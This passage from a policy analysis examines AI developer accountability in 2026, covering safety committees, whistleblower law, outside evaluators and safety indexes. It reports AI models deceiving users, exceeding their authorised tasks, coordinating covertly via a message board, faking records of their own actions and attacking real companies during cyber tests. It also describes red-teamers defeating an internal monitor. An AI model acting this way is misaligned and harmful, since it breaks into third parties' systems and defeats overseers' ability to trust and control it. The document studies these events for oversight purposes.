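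The attorney general gets better access than the public. Senior members of the corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. OpenAI must also give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. In Bovens' terms, the attorney general is a forum that can question OpenAI and seek consequences, even though much of the questioning happens in private. (The agreement leaves other litigation unaffected, so it did not prevent his lawsuit in November 2026.)

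Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, that it had formally requested delays to models twice and that nobody had pushed back. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review. The two formal delays are better evidence of authority than a clause in a contract, but OpenAI has not explained which problems prompted them, so the committee may have found dangers that staff had missed or may have wanted more time to review the documents.

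Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has enough resources or independence. Its members are part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI added two directors to both boards in July 2026. By September it had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, which it had to do by late October. The reviewers also noted that the contract containing the approval right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

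These reviewers had called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". Some of their doubts rest on what OpenAI has not disclosed, and the committee could have help that nobody has announced. Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is harder to dismiss. He described the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop a release.

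It is also unclear whether the committee knew, before the Hugging Face attack, about OpenAI's earlier containment failures. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation. A power to halt releases is of limited use against a dangerous test that the committee hasn't been told about.

### When a model is not released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some of these tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation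 and how it described its work to users.

Jain also said the model had performed worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not identify the two evaluations. Jain's reported remarks also do not establish who made the decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee asked for it.

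It is unclear which standard the model failed to meet. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability under its framework, and neither deception nor exceeding instructions is one of them. The framework does list reliable instruction-following as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, so Jain may have meant that the safeguards were insufficient. It is equally possible that OpenAI applied a separate standard for product releases.

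A released model would normally have come with a system card that addressed some of these questions. OpenAI promises public disclosure for "major deployments", and California also requires a transparency report when a model is deployed, so the public can learn more about a model the company considers safe enough to sell than about one it rejected.

Requiring a full report on every abandoned model would be a mistake. Developers train many versions they never release, and a company that had to publish a long document each time it abandoned one would have a reason to keep going or to shelve models quietly. Giving up a planned launch is also expensive, so OpenAI's stated concern is more believable than a promise about some future model.

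Shelving a model doesn't remove the risk if employees keep using it. The Hugging Face attack came from models that were still being tested and had not been released. How much a developer should explain depends on what it does with the model next. A short explanation of the failed tests would be enough if it deletes the model, but if it keeps using or training the model, people have reason to ask which controls apply and who approved them.

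GPT-6.1 Astra seems closer to the second situation, because in November OpenAI cited it as an example of holding back a model when the company needs "more time to meet our safety standards". The board committee is the natural recipient of a detailed account, since it can demand one without making hazardous information public. SB 53 separately requires large developers to submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A brief public statement could name the tests, the office that made the decision and the conditions for any later release.

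### Protection for employees who object

An employee may believe that a report is false, or that an executive has ignored a serious warning. OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern about possible violations of its Preparedness Framework, and promises to investigate. SB 53 legally protects a narrower group of employees from retaliation.

SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. A disclosure is protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

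Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could matter a good deal where the chief executive makes the final decision, because directors receive information that the chief executive did not choose to send them.

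The definition excludes contractors, as the San Francisco Public Press reported when the bill became law. It also excludes unpaid advisers and the staff of outside evaluators, unless the developer employs them in a covered role. Earlier drafts included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

Even some regular employees may be unprotected. As early as May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that supposedly separate agents were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance. If a team member had gone to the attorney general, protection under SB 53 would have depended partly on that person's job, however serious the problem turned out to be. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly, but it mainly concerns suspected breaches of law, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but lawful test.

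Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An Assembly committee weakened the bill on 29 August 2025, and further edits followed by 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed it. An employee who expects the law to protect them may find out only after speaking up that they do not qualify.

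Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended it in general terms. He told a hearing that public safety and innovation were compatible, and called the bill "very light touch". His spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the San Francisco Public Press asked about individual edits, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that transparency rules would produce evidence for better laws later.

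None of this explains why the bill dropped contractors. One could fairly argue for leaving out salespeople, because safety staff are the most likely to hold important information and a narrower bill was easier to pass. That argument is weaker for a contractor who runs the same dangerous-capability tests as an employee, and Woodside's case for gathering evidence is, if anything, a reason to protect both.

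## What outside evaluators and contractors answer for

Safety reports get much of their credibility from the outside testers whom SB 53's whistleblower rules leave out. These testers' responsibilities depend mostly on private terms with the developer, and two events in the summer of 2026 made some of those terms public. OpenAI let staff from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack within agreed limits. It also emerged that models from four developers had broken into real companies' systems during tests in environments that one contractor, Irregular, had set up.

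### Who chooses, pays and edits

In nearly every arrangement, the developer first chooses which outsiders to let in. SB 53 does not require outside audits, and as Mission Local pointed out, investigators could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI allowed it. The developer then decides what the outsider will see, such as a model with its safeguards switched off, internal records or a draft report. The two sides must also agree on which questions the outsider will answer and what it may publish. Government institutes, nonprofits and companies agree to rather different terms.

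| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | METR | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Part of the UK government | Nonprofit | Company with venture investors |
| Who pays | The government | METR's funders, though developers give it free use of their models | The developers |
| Who designs the work | AISI | METR, after agreeing a scope with the developer | Irregular, with the developer |
| What the developer may cut | Not stated in accounts of the 2026 tests | In the OpenAI investigation, almost any non-public information | Not stated in accounts of the 2026 tests |

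Payment by the labs is the obvious threat to a contractor's independence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the AI labs as the company's customers. Irregular also has investors to satisfy, having raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. A contractor in that position loses income if a lab takes its business elsewhere.

METR does not accept payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free credits to use their models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that they used about $400,000 of credits while investigating OpenAI. That is a lot of computing for six days, but they used it for the investigation itself. METR had also just raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it hardly depended on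 the free credits.

An evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access. Wijk and his co-authors acknowledged that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These worries affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, which most readers would not have guessed from the word "independent" in the title. Wijk's team still stood by its substantive conclusions.

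AISI is publicly funded, but it too needs developers to cooperate, as the slow start to its pre-release testing in 2024 showed. Anthropic has described its work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as a partnership that works best when technical teams collaborate closely. Close collaboration probably produces better tests, but it also makes it harder for readers to distinguish the institute's view from the developer's.

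Sometimes an outsider reviews a developer's argument instead of testing a model. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. METR reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February, then a revised version it received on 3 March. It attached an appendix on the review process to each review and promised a further update if Anthropic's public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. In this kind of work, Anthropic answers for the claims and METR for its opinion of them. But METR reviewed a fuller text than the public could read, so readers had to trust its judgement that the differences were unimportant.

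### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in different outsiders for different parts of the Hugging Face investigation. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's, and that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI presents CrowdStrike as an adviser that helped validate key findings, whereas METR and Redwood published their own report. OpenAI therefore answers for the published account of the break-in, and the three investigators answer for their account of how the models behaved.

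Mission Local reported that OpenAI "limited investigators to 18 days, from June 26 through July 13". Those dates correctly give the period of events the investigators could examine, not how long they had to work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and kept revising the report elsewhere until shortly before it came out on 26 August. Virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice they examined a period shorter than 18 days.

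Wijk and colleagues confirm Mission Local's other claim, that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or whether OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem properly. Mission Local says they did so at OpenAI's behest. The investigators are less specific, writing that OpenAI set the dates and that both sides agreed on the scope.

Six of the seven questions in that scope closely matched ones that METR had proposed for such investigations in a post on 28 July, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark the models were attempting, had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, partly because an estimated 30–40% of its targets were impossible to exploit in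 the intended way. The question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI.

The investigators did not examine three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

As a result, the report is mostly about what the models did and has very little about what people at OpenAI did. For example, on 27 June, within the agreed period, the incident responders advised that the suspicious evaluation need not stop, but none of the seven questions covered whether that advice was sound. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

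The investigators' access improved greatly over time. The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. The full record of the message board the models had used to coordinate arrived late on the last day. Wijk and colleagues then sent OpenAI a proposal for a more complete set, but said they could proceed without it if the report described the gaps, and OpenAI chose to proceed without it.

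After a second visit, the investigators suspected that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and estimated that they had seen roughly 30% of it. It invited them back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators estimated that the final collection covered a little over 90% of the models' activity on the message board in the week of the attack.

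The investigators learned only from the extra data on their third visit that some models had successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions, which became one of the report's main conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for the later invitations, since it could have stopped after two days and still advertised an outside investigation. But the investigators could not have insisted on a third visit, and without it they would have published a less alarming report in good faith.

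The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs: running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Wijk and his co-authors interviewed about nine researchers and eventually had most of the transcripts, but they were never able to run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

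Wijk and colleagues also had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5% or so of the attackers. They warned that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the models they were reading about, and might have deliberately misled the researchers. They noticed no cases of lying, but were not confident that they would have caught one. Using another company's model would have avoided relying on a model involved in the attacks, but OpenAI would have had to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

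OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, after they had used more than a hundred in their private version. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. They had to wait for OpenAI's reply to each draft, which took up to five days.

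The main protection for readers is the investigators' statement at the top of the report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The statement is useful because it gives the investigators something definite to answer for. If important evidence turned out to be missing without any notice in the text, they would have signed a false statement. The statement does not help with evidence they never saw.

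The investigators published their report on the same day as OpenAI's, but they did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims. OpenAI can therefore cite the investigators on how the models behaved, but not to support its account of its safeguards or its response.

### The tests in Irregular's environments

The incidents at Irregular happened in a different kind of test, in which a developer or contractor sets up a simulated network, hides a piece of information in it and asks a model to break in and find it. In several of these tests between April and July 2026, the simulation had an internet connection that it should not have had, and models attacked real companies.

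| Developer | Who ran and configured the test | Who found the fault | Who told the public | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular supplied the environment; Anthropic supplied the prompt | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and a misconfiguration |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI, on 4 August | A misconfiguration of the test environment |
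| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | Meta, by 7 August | A misconfiguration involving Irregular |
| Google | Irregular, in May | Unclear | Google confirmed it after the other three | Unclear |

Anthropic's case is the best documented. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the search. By the next day it had found six runs in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

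The earliest incidents dated from April, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months. Irregular, which operated the environment, learned of it from a customer. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta may have found out the same way, but the public accounts do not establish this.

Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access. The company attributed the error to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which implies that the two had different ideas of how the environment worked. It also listed precautions that it and Irregular had both neglected, such as reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Following the engineering custom of reviewing accidents without assigning blame, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is generous but does not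 admit sole responsibility.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Irregular could answer for an open connection, but Anthropic was responsible for the models' dispositions. Anthropic also conceded that its security work earlier in the year had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

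There is less evidence about the other developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular replied that it had no open issues and that the events did not involve a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of a sealed environment. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quotes a press report that Gemini entered protected systems at three companies during an Irregular test in May. Google confirmed this, but the quoted passage does not make clear who left the connection open or who found it.

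Irregular published its own account in August. It focuses on one scenario, in which its engineers gave a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real internet domain. Irregular put this down to "human oversight", meaning a mistake, and said that the domain was obscure and that its usual check had missed it. It wrote that internet access "was unintentionally made available" but did not say by whom.

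Irregular also said that labs typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that testing a model takes at least thousands of simulations. Realistic tests sometimes need the internet because real attackers use it. It said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Anthropic's rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is consistent with that figure, though the two companies may not have been counting the same tests.

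These explanations are fair accounts of why the fault was hard to spot while a test was running, but they don't explain why nobody checked beforehand that the environment was sealed. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that log monitoring "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

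The number of incidents is also in dispute. Irregular said that the later disclosures all concerned the issue Anthropic had first reported, that this issue came from a single scenario, and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only that the OpenAI and Meta cases repeated the Anthropic incident with the matching name, but in that case Irregular, which ran the environment, has given almost no explanation for Anthropic's other two. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

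Google's case makes Irregular's account look even less complete. Irregular wrote in its summary that it had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers", but Google had not yet confirmed the attacks by Gemini. Further down, Irregular wrote that it had timed the post around "some of the relevant parties". Irregular may not have known about Google's case in August, or may have known and left the disclosure to its customer. If it was keeping a customer's confidence, the public could not learn the true number of incidents from the company best placed to count them.

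The Record reported that Irregular did not say whether the affected companies had been told. This criticism seems wrong, since Irregular writes in the current version of its post that it made sure they were told.

AISI also had an incident that summer, and handled it differently. It had deliberately connected a test to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. The test began on 25 July, and some models then acted outside the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI identified 19 events, and OpenAI reported that two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 involved another developer's model.

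AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published a technical report the next day. It said its own instructions may have contributed, because they had not told the models how they could use the internet. According to The Record, AISI also named the models, counted the events, gave the detection times and promised an independent review. Its choice to allow internet access was arguably riskier than Irregular's mistake, but outsiders can find out what AISI did and judge it. AISI also had no paying customers whose announcements it needed to wait for.

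The companies whose systems the models entered never consented to a test, and an agreement between the developer and the evaluator about who checks the network does not protect them. From their point of view, it makes sense to hold the developer and the evaluator each fully responsible, and to let those two divide that responsibility between themselves.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a written set of practices. Testers should run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and verify this before each one. They should check that the task can be solved, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because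 a false claim helped cause the July incidents. Anthropic resumed external cyber tests on these terms by the end of August.

If a supposedly sealed environment again turns out to be open, both sides will find it harder to blame a misunderstanding. But the developer also gains influence over the tests. When a tester needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. If this applied to AISI, a company would have some say over how a government body tests its product. The safety reasons are strong in this case, but a developer could use the same kind of condition to block a test it disliked.

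### The promise to embed evaluators

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator would presumably work inside the company for long periods, and so could see risky work on unreleased models, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

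Outside evaluators have published useful work since then, but nothing that clearly fulfils the pledges. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This partly covered a subject that the August investigation had excluded, but a test of the monitoring in the autumn cannot establish why it failed in July. On 20 October and 5 November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

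METR was doing all of these things before the pledges. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems in a project METR published in March, and in May METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. OpenAI has therefore accepted a kind of scrutiny that Anthropic had already accepted. This is progress, but a three-week project is short and temporary. METR's descriptions of the autumn projects do not connect them with the pledges. Evaluators may be working inside either company under confidentiality terms. If so, the companies could at least announce who the evaluators are and what they may publish.

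In July, Anthropic said METR's planned review of the July incidents would include access to all the transcripts and the chance to run the relevant models, which is more than OpenAI allowed. Anthropic was still planning the review on 31 August, and METR's list of publications did not include it as of 5 November.

The experience at OpenAI suggests that an embedded evaluator, to be independent, would need a right to request and receive data instead of waiting for another invitation. It would also have to be free to ask about the company's conduct as well as its models', including whether staff acted on warnings. The developer could still remove dangerous details and real trade secrets, but it would have to do so by a deadline, and someone else would settle disputes. A fixed term and funding from outside the company would stop the developer from replacing an evaluator after an unwelcome finding.

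Developers have a serious objection to giving outsiders that much access, because each additional person who can see unreleased models or training methods gives thieves another way to steal them. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Vetting evaluators and having them work on the developer's premises would reduce this risk without requiring the developer to choose the questions or edit the answers.

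An unredacted report could also go to a body with the power to act on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, could receive the full findings even when the public gets a shorter version. Evaluators could then take disputes over redactions to the committee, and the committee would depend less on what executives choose to tell it.

Evaluators who visit a developer after an accident can answer for the accuracy of their report, but those embedded there beforehand may also have to explain why they missed a warning or failed to pass it on. If METR had staff embedded at a developer the next time that developer's models attacked an outside company, METR would be a poor choice to investigate because it would be reviewing its own work. Few organisations can do this kind of investigation, so the developer might struggle to find another.

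## Who reads the reports and what they find

Most readers of a system card never use the unreleased model or see the developer's records. They can read the published text and the company's earlier documents, and they can ask questions, which the company may ignore.

### Readers outside government

In the clearest case of a reader acting on a safety report, Anthropic searched its own test runs after its rival OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Both companies also have reason to read rivals' reports to learn what competitors' models can do, because some promises in their own frameworks depend on what competitors do.

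Journalists can put questions to a company and publish the answer. In July 2026 the news agency AFP asked Mistral, a French developer, why it had come last in a safety ranking by the Future of Life Institute. Mistral answered that the ranking's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That is a thin answer, but the institute had contacted Mistral repeatedly and never got a reply to its survey. (Press coverage needs checking too. The same article put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, when the institute had placed them the other way round.)

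Watchdog groups compare what a company promised with what it did, and can report discrepancies to a regulator. The Midas Project did this with its allegations against OpenAI, which the next section examines. Academic raters, like the SaferAI researchers who graded the frameworks, apply one set of criteria to many companies. Some of this work depends on very few people. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two websites that tracked developers' safety practices and claims, and as of July 2026 neither had been updated since September 2025.

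The other potential readers have money at stake. A business customer could insist on contract terms or choose another supplier, an investor could withhold funds, and an insurer could charge more or refuse cover. It is unclear whether any of them has done so because of a safety report. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article aimed at buyers, presented the institute's grades as raising questions about AI vendors, but it isn't evidence that buyers act on such coverage.

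### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it grades AI companies on safety, hoping that bad publicity will counteract the commercial pressure to cut corners. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies and military use.

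The institute's staff gather the evidence from system cards, company policies, news reports and benchmark results. They also send each company a survey. The 2026 survey had 35 questions and was the first to ask about outside evaluators' financial and governance ties to the company. Seven volunteer experts then grade the areas they know about, from A to F. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to get an overall score.

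| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score) | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- (0.88) | F | D | Yes |
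| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D | No |
| xAI | D | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger and has lasted through the latest three of the index's four editions.

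The reviewers' comments are often more informative than the letters. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding, so at least one point that had been hard to find in successive versions of company policies reached a wide audience.

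The grades are based mostly on what companies report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that overstated its safeguards could therefore get a better grade than one that described its safeguards accurately.

OpenAI's first-place ranking for risk assessment shows another limit. OpenAI ranked first because it ran a broad set of tests and used varied outside testers, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The reviewers could have been right about the breadth of the testing, since breadth has little to do with whether the tests are properly contained.

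A company also cannot work out exactly why it got its grade. The institute publishes the evidence, but it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. The SaferAI study's scores are easier to dispute because each one came with evidence and reasoning.

Companies could also question the institute's neutrality. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern its own projects. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it would be safe. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose staff co-wrote a critical review of OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, which is defensible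 if it means financial conflicts. Bias of this kind could affect a close ranking, but it can't account for three F grades.

Mistral's objection is partly fair. It releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, and one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training. A developer of open models is very unlikely to meet that standard. But it can still publish a full safety framework, which the reviewers also asked Mistral to do.

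### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each sufficiently specific disclosure. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing and labour behind a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards. One indicator is whether the company discloses its risk thresholds, and another is whether it names the outsiders who tested the model before release.

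The researchers asked 23 companies to write a report addressing every indicator, and seven did. They compiled reports themselves for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, using public documents and a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent found relevant information that the people had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, though it also returned irrelevant material that an expert had to remove.

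Two researchers independently scored each answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then showed every company its provisional score. Companies could dispute it or disclose more, and the average score rose by almost ten points as a result. A company's final score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into the exercise.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. These companies disclosed more about risks than about how they built their models. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned three of the five points for risks, but at most three of the 34 for data, computing and other resources. Google and Meta each earned one of the five risk points, and xAI earned none.

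The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, reported this as a decline in transparency. The size of the decline is uncertain because the researchers kept only nine of the previous year's indicators unchanged and made others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

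The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic prepared one in 2024 but not in 2025.

A high score means that a company answered many questions, not that its models are safe. A company gets the point for disclosing its risk thresholds, however high they are. It can also earn some points by naming a supplier that holds the information, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. IBM's score of 95 reflects impressive openness, but it doesn't mean that IBM protects better against catastrophic misuse than Anthropic does.

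The index also provides some of the best evidence that outside ratings can change what companies publish. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators because the researchers asked for it. These requests worked only while companies chose to cooperate. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a low ranking but gain little from a high one. This would explain why the five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle.

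The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may demand more information, but the index does not establish why these companies disclose more. One company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that focus on business customers, which is hard to reconcile with those results.

### Whether the evidence supports the conclusions

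A detailed report can still reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. Stein-Perlman made this criticism in 2025 of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies often reported strong results on biological and cybersecurity tests without explaining why those results meant the models were safe.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does better on this point in biology, because it gives the model's scores alongside the levels that would have caused concern. Readers can then debate whether OpenAI set those levels correctly, instead of guessing what they were.

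Missing details about methods can make a conclusion impossible to check. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that no company published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards, and that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability being tested. This would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of a dangerous ability, but could make it look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

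Researchers have proposed standards for what developers should report, such as STREAM for chemical and biological tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM. Reports from outside the frontier companies have more basic gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers. More than 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

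Standards of this kind measure how complete the documentation is, so a bad test can score well if the developer describes it in full. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes its own completeness score, warns that developers could present a high score as proof of rigorous testing.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to checking the reasoning itself, but METR worked from an unredacted copy. A reader with only the public version can point out a gap in the argument but may not know whether the missing evidence exists.

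### Late and missing cards

A model card is less useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model if it comes out after the model does. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later, on 16 April. Google had called the first release experimental and said that documentation would come when the model was generally available. The experimental label made little difference to risk, since the public could already use the model.

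OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without one. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and one at Anthropic called the release reckless. Rivals' staff know normal practice, so they are well placed to notice when a company departs from it. They also have an interest in making a competitor look bad, though anyone could confirm that Grok 4 had no system card.

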